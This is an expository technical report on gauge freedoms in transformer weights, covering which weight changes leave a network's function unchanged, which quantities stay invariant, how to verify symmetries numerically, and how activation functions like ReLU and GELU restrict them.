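# Gauge freedoms in transformer weights and the weight quantities that stay invariant

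## When two weight settings are the same model

A gauge freedom, or weight symmetry, is a change to a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leaves the function the network computes exactly the same. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have many such freedoms because several of their matrices act directly one after another, so a change to one can cancel a change to the next. A number computed from the weights may therefore reflect only which of many equivalent settings training happened to reach, rather than the function the network computes.

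The smallest example has two weights and computes y = a·b·x. The settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (6, 1) both give y = 6x for every x. The function determines the product ab, which is 6, but not a itself, which could even be a million if b were six millionths.

The freedom is larger when the two numbers are replaced by matrices. A network that computes y = x W_1 W_2, with x a row vector, gives the same y if W_1 becomes W_1 M and W_2 becomes M^-1 W_2, for any invertible matrix M of the right size, because M M^-1 is the identity. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the case where M is a rotation to explain why the intermediate vector x W_1 has no preferred axes. They also point out that if a nonlinear function is applied to each coordinate of x W_1 separately, the rotation and its inverse no longer cancel in general.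 Finding the freedoms of a transformer therefore requires knowing which matrices are multiplied directly and which have a nonlinear function between them.

### The transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a row of the embedding matrix W_E for each one. This row, a vector of length d, is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer takes input from and adds output to. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes a layer as "reading" from the stream through one linear map and "writing" to it by adding the result of another. The matrices for these two maps are therefore called readers and writers.

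Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feedforward block. In a pre-norm transformer, the usual modern design, each block first normalises a copy of the stream, and the stream itself stays unnormalised. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, used in Llama 2 and other models, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square before applying its gain. x̂ denotes the normalised vector.

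An attention block has several heads working in parallel. In one head, the token at position i has the query x̂_i W_Q, and each token j at or before that position has the key x̂_j W_K. The dot product of query and key, divided by √k, is the attention score:

x̂_i W_Q W_K^T x̂_j^T / √k

A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights α_ij that sum to one, and the head adds Σ_j α_ij x̂_j W_V W_O to the stream. The feedforward block adds g(x̂ W_in) W_out, where the activation function g (commonly ReLU or GELU) acts separately on each of m numbers, called neurons. After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U gives one score, or logit, for each of the v vocabulary entries, and a softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

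| Matrix | Size | Role | What happens next to its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | v×d | writer | starts the stream |
| W_Q | d×k | reader | dot product with the keys |
| W_K | d×k | reader | dot product with the queries |
| W_V | d×k | reader | weighted sum over tokens, then W_O |
| W_O | k×d | writer | addition to the stream |
| W_in | d×m | reader | activation function g |
| W_out | m×d | writer | addition to the stream |
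| W_U | d×v | reader | softmax |

The table omits biases, as do many recent models. If a matrix has a bias, the bias changes with it. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so they write W_V W_O as W_O W_V and W_Q W_K^T as W_Q^T W_K. In either notation, the four attention matrices affect the model's output only through these two products, and each pair behaves much like a and b.

### Functions, orbits and invariants

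*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), contains most of the vocabulary for this subject. For a given architecture, θ denotes a complete setting of the weights, and the realization map sends each θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. For the toy network, the map sends (a, b) to "multiply by ab". A function's fiber is the set of all weight settings that the map sends to that function, so the fiber of "multiply by 6" is the curve ab = 6.

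A symmetry is an invertible rule for changing θ that leaves f_θ(x) the same for every θ and every x. The toy model has one for each nonzero number t, which replaces (a, b) with (ta, b/t). For example, t = 3 turns (2, 3) into (6, 1). Applying t and then s is the same as applying st, t = 1 changes nothing, and 1/t undoes t. Transformations that can be combined and undone like this form a group. The toy model's group is the nonzero numbers under multiplication, called GL(1). The matrices M in the earlier example form GL(k), the group of all invertible k×k matrices. When only rotations and reflections of d coordinates preserve the function, the group is O(d).

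The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the chosen symmetries can turn it into. The orbit of (2, 3) contains every (2t, 3/t), which fills the curve ab = 6. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the quotient space by treating each orbit as a single point. Leaving aside ab = 0, this reduces the toy model's two-dimensional plane of weights to a line, with one point for each value of ab.

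An invariant is a quantity that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The product ab is invariant, and so is anything computed from ab alone. The weight a is covariant, which means that it changes by a known rule, in this case a → ta. The intermediate value ax is also covariant because it is multiplied by the same factor t, and b is multiplied by 1/t. Neither ax nor b is very informative alone, but their product is the output, in which the factors t and 1/t cancel. Similarly, the individual coordinates of a query vector in an attention head depend on an arbitrary choice, but the vector's dot product with a key from the same weight setting is a real attention score.

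Gauge fixing means choosing one standard representative from each orbit by a stated rule. In the toy model, the rule a = 1 gives (1, 6), and the rule a = |b| gives (√6, √6). Carmo Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, uses a balancing rule like the second for ReLU neurons, where the product of the incoming and outgoing weight norms is invariant and their ratio is free.

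The zero function is an exception because its fiber contains three orbits. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 computes this function, so its fiber is the two axes together, but no rescaling turns (0, 5) into (5, 0), or either of them into (0, 0). Rescaling never changes how many of the two weights equal zero, so this count is an invariant. Yet the count is 1 for (0, 5) and 2 for (0, 0), which compute the same function. A quantity can therefore be invariant under the known symmetries without being determined by the function. In the toy model, this happens only on a set of measure zero, and a statement that holds everywhere outside such a set is called generic.

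### Continuous and discrete freedom

The sign of t splits the toy's orbit into two branches. A continuous path of equivalent settings, all with positive t, connects (2, 3) to (6, 1). No such path connects (2, 3) to (−2, −3), because it would have to cross a = 0, where the function is different.

Permutations are also discrete changes. Reordering the neurons of a feedforward block, by moving the columns of W_in and the rows of W_out together, only changes the order in which the block adds up the same terms. The same is true of reordering whole attention heads within a layer, if each head keeps its four matrices. Four neurons can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than three million.

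Zhao and colleagues explain that continuous symmetries join equivalent weight settings into connected sets on which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is constant, while discrete symmetries produce separate copies of the same solution. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) illustrates the continuous case with a loss that depends on two weights u and v only through u² + v², so that its minima form a circle. Fixing v at zero before training does no harm in this example, but removing other spare weights can, because some give training a way around a bad local minimum even if they end up at zero.

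### Exact symmetries and coincidences

Many changes to a trained network leave its output unchanged but are not symmetries. Van Nierop gives a good test for telling them apart. It must be possible to state the rule for the change without knowing the weights, so that it would work before, during or after training, and the output must stay the same for every possible input.

A single ReLU neuron shows what the filter removes. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(ax + b) is the zero function both at (a, b) = (0, 0) and at (0, −1). Subtracting 1 from b leaves the function unchanged here, but it would change almost any other neuron. Zhao and colleagues use this example, from earlier work on ReLU networks, to show that two settings can compute the same function even when no rescaling or permutation links them. The discussion of completeness covers whether transformers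 have many such coincidences.

Some weight changes preserve the loss or the average prediction but not the function itself. If a training loss depends only on dot products between pairs of outputs, rotating all the outputs changes the predictions but not the loss. A change can also preserve only the average prediction. Suppose a linear model predicts xW and the average input is x̄. Replacing W by AW, where A is any invertible matrix with x̄A = x̄, keeps the average prediction and therefore the average signed error, though individual predictions may change a lot. Zhao and colleagues count these as symmetries of the loss and of the data distribution, and they also describe data-dependent transformations that keep the output fixed only on a chosen batch. None of these is a gauge freedom in the sense used here. Testing on a sample of text cannot always distinguish them from gauge freedoms, because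 changes to a neuron that is inactive throughout the sample can leave the tested outputs the same but alter outputs on other text.

Whether two weight settings are the same model also depends on which output is compared. Adding the same vector to every column of W_U shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount. This shift cancels in the softmax, so the change is a symmetry of the probabilities but not of the logits.

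### Where the word "gauge" comes from

In physics, the word "gauge" first referred to length. *Gauge Principle and QED* (Straumann, 2005) traces it to Hermann Weyl's 1918 attempt to unify gravity and electromagnetism. Weyl used the German *Eich-* in its everyday sense of calibration, and his theory allowed the unit of length to be chosen freely at each point. Einstein objected that an atomic clock's rate would then depend on the path it had taken, which contradicts the stable spectra of atoms. Weyl eventually gave up the theory as physics but kept its mathematics. In 1929 he moved the freedom from length to the phase of the quantum wave function, as Fritz London had suggested. The English word dates from the same year, according to *Historical roots of gauge invariance* (Jackson and Okun, 2001).

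Physicists encountered gauge freedom before it had that name. In the nineteenth century, they described magnetic forces with a vector potential and had competing formulas for it. Helmholtz showed in 1870 that these formulas were physically equivalent. The potential corresponds to a, and the measurable field to the invariant product ab. Straumann writes of Weyl's geometry that "only gauge classes have an absolute meaning," and the same applies to weights.

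Biologists have borrowed the term "gauge freedom" for a similar problem. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, study models that predict what a DNA or protein sequence does. In standard protein models, a parameter for the interaction between two amino acids does not measure the strength of that interaction, because changes to other parameters can offset a change to it and leave the predictions the same. The companion paper, *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, adds that differences between parameter settings that make the same predictions have no biological meaning "even in principle". Posfai and colleagues also found a drawback to designing models without this redundancy. In many of their models, parameters correspond to individual letters of the sequence only if the redundancy stays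 in.

*Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai, 2024) treats a neural network's function as the physical observable and redundancy in its weights as gauge symmetry. Its main results concern networks whose depth is a continuous variable, where the redundancy consists of smooth joint changes of coordinates on data and depth that leave the input and output ends fixed. Van Nierop worked out the case of a standard transformer later the same year. By November 2026, *Your Query Is My Key*, a paper on saving attention parameters, called the dependence on W_Q W_K^T a gauge symmetry with little introduction.

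In one respect, the word "gauge" fits networks better than it fits modern physics, because rescaling a by t and b by 1/t is a change of units, as in Weyl's original theory, and not a change of phase. Locality is harder to carry over. A physical gauge transformation can vary from point to point in space and time, and requiring that freedom introduces new quantities called connections, which *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) links to the appearance of forces. A network's redundancy is in its weights rather than across space and time. Hashimoto and colleagues see a counterpart to locality in networks, since rescaling one neuron changes only the weights attached to it. One can likewise transform each attention head independently.

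The residual stream, by contrast, needs the same rotation at every layer because skip connections carry it past each block unchanged. Van Nierop shows that adding matrices to the skip connections would permit a separate rotation at each layer. These matrices would act roughly as a gauge connection, and on this view an ordinary transformer is a partly gauge-fixed model in which they all equal the identity. However, Hashimoto and colleagues expect no conserved quantity from the symmetry in their continuous-depth networks, and they find no counterpart of the Higgs mechanism, by which gauge particles acquire mass.

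The analogy with physics can mislead when applied to training. A physicist's choice of gauge never affects a prediction, but two equivalent weight settings can compute different functions after the next step of gradient descent. Carmo Terin trained a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons on a one-dimensional regression task, with and without a penalty that pulls each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms towards balance. At a learning rate of 0.02, plain training became unstable and the penalised version did not, although its validation error was worse than that of plain training at lower rates. The experiment is very small, but it is enough to show that a model's position on an orbit can affect how it trains.

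### What can be a fact about the model

Multiplying an attention head's W_Q by a nonzero constant c and dividing its W_K by c leaves the model's function unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes this as changing only the units used to measure the head. The same model could therefore have had a W_Q of any nonzero size, so a report that one head has an unusually large W_Q is true of the stored weights but tells us nothing about the function. The question throughout this report is which statements about weights are also facts about the model.

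If a quantity differs between two weight settings that compute the same function, the function does not determine it. The function may not determine an invariant quantity either, since the count of zeros in the toy network was invariant but differed between two settings that compute the same function. Someone who plans to train the model further, or who wants to explain how it arrives at its answers, may reasonably take "the model" to mean more than a map from inputs to outputs.

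## How to find a symmetry and check it

Most known symmetries of a transformer come from taking two weight matrices with some operation between them, multiplying the first by an invertible matrix, and checking whether a change to the second can undo the effect. A condition on derivatives gives another way to find candidates. Comparing the transformed model's outputs with the original's catches mistakes in either method.

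### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

Suppose part of a network computes S(xW)P, where W and P are weight matrices and S is whatever happens between them. If S(zM) = S(z)N for every z, with M and N invertible, then changing W to WM and P to N^-1 P doesn't change the result. Finding symmetries therefore means finding the invertible matrices M for which such an N exists.

For W_V and W_O, S is the attention-weighted sum over tokens. The sum is linear, and its weights α_ij do not depend on W_V, so

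Σ_j α_ij (x̂_j W_V M) = (Σ_j α_ij x̂_j W_V) M

and every invertible k×k matrix passes through. W_V can become W_V M if W_O becomes M^-1 W_O. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at low numerical precision, uses the case where M is a rotation to suppress outlying values. Rotating the outputs of the feedforward neurons would serve the same purpose, but the activation function g gets in the way. W_out can absorb the inverse rotation, while W_in cannot absorb the rotation itself, so the network would have to perform it as an extra step.

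The dot product of a query and a key is qk^T, which transposes the key. If W_Q becomes W_Q M, then W_K must become W_K M^-T, where M^-T is the inverse transpose of M, because (qM)(kM^-T)^T = qMM^-1k^T = qk^T. Anything that acts on queries and keys before the dot product, such as a rotary position embedding, restricts M further.

In a model with biases, the query is x̂W_Q + b_Q, so b_Q becomes b_Q M, b_K becomes b_K M^-T and b_V becomes b_V M. The output bias stays the same. Forgetting to transform b_Q changes the attention pattern. Forgetting to transform b_K changes the output in a model with rotary embeddings, but is harmless without them, because the error then shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift.

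### The infinitesimal condition

Continuous symmetries can also be found one small step at a time. Write A for W_Q and B for W_K, and let M = I + εX, where X is any k×k matrix and ε is tiny. To first order, and leaving out the factor ε, the two matrices change by

δA = AX, δB = −BX^T

and their product AB^T changes by

δA B^T + A δB^T = AXB^T − AXB^T = 0.

Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. A small weight change v alters the outputs by Jv to first order, so a symmetry direction must satisfy Jv = 0, which means it lies in the kernel of J. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*: if a connected group acts smoothly on the weights, and its directions satisfy Jv = 0 at every weight setting and for every input, then the group leaves the outputs unchanged.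 The outputs have zero rate of change along each path the symmetry traces, so they stay constant, and a finite number of such paths reaches every element of the group.

The derivative must be zero at every weight setting, because a zero derivative at one setting does not establish a symmetry. For example, y = w²x has zero derivative with respect to w at w = 0, but any nonzero change to w from there changes the function. A trained network can have many directions with zero derivative at its particular weights without having a symmetry for each one. The derivative condition also cannot detect permutation symmetries, because permutations cannot be made in small steps.

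Kim shows that when A and B both have full rank, the directions (AX, −BX^T) make up the entire kernel of the derivative of AB^T, so no other directions leave the product unchanged to first order. The kernel has dimension k², one for each entry of X.

*Your Query Is My Key* derives a matching identity for gradients, in the case without position encoding. The loss L does not change along any of these directions, so its gradient must be perpendicular to all of them, which amounts to

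A^T ∇_A L = (∇_B L)^T B.

Both sides are k×k matrices that you can compute from a single backward pass. If the head has biases, they go into A and B as an extra row. The identity fails if L includes a penalty on the weights, such as weight decay, or if some operation between queries and keys removes part of the gauge freedom.

### Testing a candidate numerically

On a computer, "the same output" means the same up to rounding, as van Nierop notes. To test a symmetry, one copies the model, transforms the copy's weights, runs both models on the same inputs and records the largest difference between their logits. Kim also records how often the top prediction changes, and treats any later comparison as invalid if the two models fail this test.

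Rounding alone can produce surprisingly large differences in the logits. Kim rescaled heads, neurons and low-rank factors in ways that would leave the outputs unchanged in exact arithmetic. The tests used single precision (about seven significant digits), with TF32, a faster but less precise GPU mode for multiplying matrices, switched off. The largest logit difference was about 0.000001 for factored classifier layers, 0.00001 to 0.0001 for most of the transformers, and 0.006 for GPT-2-medium. In GPT-2-large, the top prediction changed at one position out of roughly 2,000, presumably because two tokens were almost tied.

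No single threshold suits such a range. A threshold loose enough for GPT-2-medium would also pass a wrong transformation whose effect is small. Repeating the test in double precision, which has about 16 digits, is better. Rounding error should then fall by a factor of several hundred million, while a real difference between the two functions will barely change.

The choice of M also affects the error. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, measures how unevenly it stretches vectors. M can enlarge the rounding error in a query, M^-T can enlarge the key that multiplies it, and together they can multiply the score's error by roughly the condition number. At a condition number of a million, single precision gives about one reliable digit, so a valid symmetry appears to fail the check. Random 64×64 matrices with normally distributed entries typically have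 condition numbers in the hundreds. A safer choice is a random rotation, then stretches by factors between ½ and 2, then another random rotation, which keeps the condition number at 4 or below.

M should not be too simple either. If M is a multiple of the identity, then M^-1 and M^-T are equal, so the test cannot detect a missing transpose. A scalar also commutes with the rotations in rotary embeddings, which most matrices do not. Scaling by a power of two is still useful because it introduces no rounding error, barring overflow or underflow, so any difference points to a mistake in the code or the algebra.

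The test needs a control, a transformation of similar size that should change the output, to show that the test can fail. An easy one is to use M^-1 in place of M^-T. Rotary models allow another control, a general invertible change to queries and keys, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows no longer preserves attention once the rotations come between them. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, tested GPT-2 models and found agreement to machine precision for valid transformations and large errors for invalid ones.

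The inputs should include long sequences, rare tokens and random strings as well as ordinary text. Testing a model with random weights also helps, since a true symmetry does not depend on training. A freshly initialised model is not random enough because its biases usually start at zero and its normalisation gains at one, which hides two of the most common mistakes.

### A checklist of common mistakes

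- Leaving biases behind when transforming W_Q, W_K or W_V.
- Giving each query head its own M when several heads share a key head. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the rule for these models as one freedom per key group, not one per head. Shared value heads need the same care.
- Rotating the residual stream before folding the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them.
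- Transforming W_E but not W_U, or the reverse, in a model that uses one stored matrix for both.
- Applying a general M to queries and keys in a model with rotary embeddings.
- Multiplying on the wrong side, since many libraries store a weight matrix as the transpose of the one in the equations.
- Leaving dropout on, so that even two identical copies give different outputs.

### Searching for symmetries automatically

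Deriving a symmetry by hand requires thinking of the right matrix to insert. Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead search for symmetries using the infinitesimal condition.

Zhao and colleagues' simplest method needs only linear algebra. It assumes that the direction of change depends on the weights θ through v(θ) = Cθ + c, where the matrix C and vector c are unknown. The requirement Jv(θ) = 0 is then linear in C and c. They sampled 512 random weight settings with four inputs each, stacked the equations and found all the solutions to the combined system. In a linear network of three 2×2 matrices, they found eight independent directions, the number expected from inserting an invertible 2×2 matrix at each of the two joins. In small ReLU networks, they recovered the known neuron rescalings. Finite transformations built from these solutions changed the weights by about 4 to 6 percent and changed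 the outputs by only about 10^-15 in double precision. They then rebuilt the solutions with rational coefficients and verified them exactly.

This method does not scale to large models, because p weights give p(p+1) unknowns. Three 2×2 matrices have 12 weights and therefore 156 unknowns, while a million weights would give about a trillion. The method also misses symmetries whose directions depend on the weights in a more complicated way.

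For those, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to carry out the transformation. They learn a set of matrices h_1, …, h_r, called generators, whose exponentials exp(th_i) can be multiplied together to form a group. The network takes a group element and a weight setting and returns new weights, and it is built so that the identity element changes nothing. Training penalises any first-order change in the output. It also penalises any difference between the weights produced by applying two transformations in a row and those produced by applying their product. Two more penalties keep the method from learning a transformation that does nothing or learning the same one several times.

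The learned transformations are only approximate. For a two-layer linear network, output errors were around 0.0005 of the typical output size, compared with 10^-15 for the linear-algebra method. All five training runs for the linear network met the researchers' accuracy targets, but only three of five did for a ReLU network, and two of five for a tanh network in which they changed the first and last layers together.

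Zhao and colleagues handle larger models by searching a small part of the network and extending the result to the whole. This works if the rest of the network depends on the chosen weights only through that part's output. For example, the search can cover all the weights into and out of a neuron, but not an arbitrary subset of them, because the neuron would then affect the output through a path the search ignored. Tied embeddings and shared key heads break this condition because another part of the model uses the same weights. In a ReLU network with 88 weights, searching the ten attached to one neuron gave output errors 5.8 times smaller than searching all 88, for a similar amount of movement in the weights.

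### Symmetries that hold only on a batch

The transformations that Zhao and colleagues found in pretrained transformers are data-dependent, so they are not gauge freedoms. One of their examples has two sigmoid neurons and a single input x:

y = u_1 σ(v_1 x) + u_2 σ(v_2 x)

Changing v_2 alters the second neuron's contribution, but a suitable change to u_1 can cancel the difference at a given x. If u_1 = u_2 = 1, v_1 = v_2 = 0 and x = 1, each neuron contributes ½ and y = 1. Raising v_2 to ln 3 increases the second contribution to ¾, and lowering u_1 to ½ reduces the first to ¼, so the output is still 1. At x = −1, however, the original network outputs 1 and the altered one outputs ½.

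The same trick works for n inputs. Adjusting the output weights of n neurons can compensate for a change in one other neuron, as long as the n neurons' activations on those inputs form an invertible matrix. The same n neurons can compensate for changes in all the others at once, so the others' incoming and outgoing weights are free. In a feedforward block with d = 2,048 and 8,192 neurons, preserving the output on 16 tokens leaves about 33.5 million of the 33.6 million weights free to vary. A short test prompt therefore gives very little evidence about whether a change to a feedforward block is a symmetry.

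Zhao and colleagues applied the method to two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. In Pythia-1B, they changed one neuron in a feedforward block and adjusted 16 others to compensate on a fixed passage of 16 tokens. The selected weights changed by 0.07 percent. The logits changed by about 1.5 parts in a million, roughly 129 times less than after a random change of similar size. Solving for the compensation directly worked slightly better than the learned transformation, so the experiment shows that the search can find this kind of cancellation in a real model, but it did not uncover a new symmetry of the architecture. In Pythia-160M, the logits changed only about 3.5 times less than after random changes.

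The same altered weights in Pythia-1B changed the logits about 15 times more on unrelated articles than on the original passage. In the small sigmoid network, the error rose from 0.00004 of the typical output size to 0.11 on a fresh input. The compensating weights solve equations for particular activations, and new text produces different activations. Inserting M and M^-1 involves no such equations, so a gauge freedom also holds on untested text.

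## Neurons with ReLU, GELU and other activation functions

In a feedforward block, a matrix inserted after W_in has to pass through the activation function before W_out can undo it. ReLU allows neurons to be reordered and each one to be rescaled by a positive factor. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions most language models use instead, allow only reordering.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

A neuron has input weights w (a column of W_in), a bias b and output weights u (a row of W_out). It adds ReLU(x̂w + b)u to the residual stream. Multiplying a number by a positive c doesn't change its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), and therefore

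ReLU(x̂(cw) + cb) · (u/c) = ReLU(x̂w + b) · u.

A ReLU neuron has input weights w = (3, 4), bias b = −5 and output weights u = (2, −1). The input (2, 1) gives a pre-activation of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the neuron adds 5u = (10, −5). Multiplying w and b by c = 10 and dividing u by c gives (30, 40), −50 and (0.2, −0.1). The same input now gives 50, and the neuron still adds (10, −5). The input (0, 1) gives −1 with the old weights and −10 with the new ones, so the neuron adds nothing in either case. A negative c would fail because it would turn the neuron on for inputs where it used to be off.

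Three quantities stay the same under this rescaling:

- the direction of the input weights, w/‖w‖, which is (0.6, 0.8) here
- the bias divided by their norm, b/‖w‖, which is −1
- the outer product wu, a d×d matrix, here with rows (6, −3) and (8, −4)

The direction and the bias ratio fix the boundary where the neuron turns on (the line 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 1 in the example) and which side of it is active. On the active side the neuron adds x̂(wu) + bu, so the outer product is the slope of its contribution. Together the three quantities determine everything the neuron does. The outer product alone isn't enough, because reversing the signs of both w and u preserves it but changes where the neuron is active.

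The norm of w is arbitrary, and so is the size of the activation, which was 5 with one set of weights and 50 with the other. Saying that one ReLU neuron fires ten times as strongly as another therefore means little unless each activation is first multiplied by the norm of the neuron's output weights. Common measures of how sharply the loss curves around a minimum also depend on this arbitrary scale. Training can still favour one scale. For example, ignoring the bias, weight decay penalises c²‖w‖² + ‖u‖²/c², which is smallest when the rescaled norms c‖w‖ and ‖u‖/c are equal.

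Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, treat the general case in which σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for positive c. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by c then requires dividing its output weights by c^p. For squared ReLU, p is 2, so doubling the input weights means dividing the output weights by four. They also describe exceptional cases with extra freedom, such as networks with dead neurons or with two neurons that compute the same feature. If two ReLU neurons have identical input weights and biases, only the sum of their output weights affects the function.

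### Which matrices pass through an activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the general rule. An invertible m×m matrix A belongs to the intertwiner group of σ if there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(zA) = σ(z)B for every z.

W_out then absorbs B^-1, and A multiplies both W_in and the biases. For two ReLU neurons, the matrix that turns (z_1, z_2) into (2z_2, z_1) is in the group, with B = A. A rotation by 45 degrees is not in the group, because it turns (−1, −2) into roughly (0.7, −2.1), which ReLU maps to (0.7, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU maps (−1, −2) to (0, 0), and no matrix B can turn (0, 0) into (0.7, 0).

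When σ(I) is invertible, A determines B. Setting z to each coordinate vector in turn gives σ(A) = σ(I)B, where σ acts on every entry, so B = σ(I)^-1 σ(A).

Finding the allowed A looks harder, but Godfrey and colleagues prove that for any ordinary nonlinear activation function A can only reorder neurons and multiply each by a number. Suppose instead that a new neuron mixed two old ones, so that its input was az_1 + a'z_2. Multiplying σ(z) by B can only give a sum of separate functions of z_1 and z_2, whose slope in z_1 does not depend on z_2. The slope of σ(az_1 + a'z_2) does depend on z_2, unless σ is a straight line. What remains is to find which multipliers a single neuron allows. These are their results for six activation functions:

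| Activation σ(x) | Allowed matrices A | Matrix B after the activation |
|---|---|---|
| x (identity) | every invertible matrix | A |
| sigmoid | permutations | A |
| ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling | A |
| leaky ReLU, negative slope between 0 and 1 | same as ReLU | A |
| Gaussian, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) | permutations with sign changes | A with every entry made positive |
| x^p, p ≥ 2 | permutations with any nonzero rescaling | A with every entry raised to the power p |

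The activation function removes nearly all the freedom that a linear block would have. A block with 8,192 neurons would have about 67 million independent directions of change if its activation function were the identity, compared with 8,192 for ReLU and none for the sigmoid.

Some blocks have symmetries outside the intertwiner group. For a network with one output and the activation x², Dong and Cheng show that the function depends on the weights only through the matrix Q = Σ a_i w_i w_i^T, where a_i is neuron i's output weight. If two neurons both have output weight 1, they contribute (xw_1)² + (xw_2)², which is the squared length of the vector (xw_1, xw_2), so rotating w_1 and w_2 into each other preserves it. No member of the intertwiner group can mix two neurons like this, and the rotation works only because the output weights add the two squares.

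### GELU and SiLU

GELU is missing from the table, though Godfrey and colleagues cover it in an appendix. It is defined as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose some nonzero c and c' satisfied GELU(cx) = c' GELU(x) for all x. Dividing by x gives

cΦ(cx) = c'Φ(x).

As x approaches zero, both Φ(cx) and Φ(x) approach ½, so c' must equal c. Then Φ(cx) = Φ(x). Because Φ is strictly increasing, cx = x and c = 1, so only permutations remain.

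SiLU is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x. The sigmoid is also ½ at zero and strictly increasing, so the same proof applies unchanged. The proof also covers the tanh approximation to GELU that GPT-2 uses.

Rescaling is a poor approximate symmetry for GELU neurons, even though they are close to linear when their input is large and positive. Godfrey and colleagues measured the root-mean-square difference between GELU(cX) and c GELU(X) for standard normal X. For large c it approaches 0.127c, about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of c GELU(X) and far above rounding error. So once the normalisation gain has been folded into W_in, the length of a GELU neuron's input weights is not arbitrary in the way a ReLU neuron's is.

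GELU has one more useful property. Since Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1,

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x.

For example, GELU(2) is about 1.954 and GELU(−2) is about −0.046, which differ by 2. Reversing the signs of w and b therefore changes a neuron's contribution by −(x̂w + b)u, which is linear in x̂ apart from a constant. If the block also had a trainable linear path that added x̂L to its output, adding wu to L and bu to the output bias would cancel this change, so every neuron would have a free sign. ReLU and SiLU satisfy the same identity, so they would gain this freedom too.

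An ordinary transformer has no such path, because its skip connection carries the stream before normalisation and the matrix on it is fixed at the identity. Reversing several neurons at once could still work, but only if the weights happen to make the neurons' corrections add up to zero.

Flipping the sign of a sigmoid's input requires only a constant correction, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). In a sigmoid block with an output bias, reversing the signs of w, b and u and adding the old u to the bias therefore leaves the block's function unchanged. The table omits this symmetry because the intertwiner group allows only matrices after the activation function, not added constants.

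### What a small group proves about neurons

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU group determines the neuron axes. Each of the m neurons corresponds to a ray in activation space along which only that neuron's activation grows. The ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map this set of m rays to itself. Conversely, if the group maps some finite set of rays to itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. With two neurons, for example, rescaling the first by a positive factor t keeps (1, 0) on the same ray but sends (1, 1) to (t, 1), which lies on a different ray for every t, so no finite set can contain them all.

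The converse doesn't hold for GELU. Permutations can move a ray to only finitely many places, so every direction belongs to a finite set that they preserve, and they leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. Because GELU's group is smaller than ReLU's, it does less to distinguish the axes from other directions. The axes still matter in a GELU network because the activation function acts along them and no allowed change of coordinates can mix them.

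Because this symmetry group is small, each neuron's activations are the same for every weight setting on the orbit, up to the neuron's position in the list and, for ReLU, its scale. The coordinates of a head's value vector are not preserved in this way, because an arbitrary invertible matrix can mix them.

The symmetry group does not show that a neuron stands for anything a person would recognise. The group depends only on the architecture, so a network with random weights has the same group as a trained one, and nobody expects the random network's neurons to mean anything. The group also does not rule out that combinations of neurons are better to study. In a GELU network, the sum of two particular neurons' activations is as well defined as either activation alone. Godfrey and colleagues present the theorem only as a possible justification for studying single neurons, and they went on to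 test it.

### Tests on image networks in 2022

Their simplest experiment used a five-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed one layer's weights and biases by either a random permutation with positive rescaling, which belongs to the ReLU group, or a random rotation. Then they froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The starting accuracy was about 87 percent, and over ten trials the ReLU group transformations reduced it significantly less than rotations did. This agrees with the algebra, since the next layer can exactly undo a permutation or positive rescaling but cannot undo a rotation for every input.

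Stitching is a harder test because it compares separately trained networks. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer, the only part that is trained. If the two networks differed only by a member of the ReLU group, a connecting layer restricted to that group could join them with no loss.

Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of these networks, now with batch normalisation and an accuracy of about 91 percent. An unrestricted linear connecting layer preserved nearly all of that accuracy. A layer that could only permute and rescale channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the ReLU layers. It also did better than a rank-one matrix, which has almost twice as many free parameters. So reordering and rescaling account for much of the difference between separately trained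 networks. Part of the remaining loss may arise because they could only approximate the best permutation.

They also stitched five pairs of vision transformers after each whole block, where the vectors belong to the residual stream. Permuting and rescaling gave large losses there. No activation function acts on those vectors coordinate by coordinate, so there is no reason for the coordinates of two models to match.

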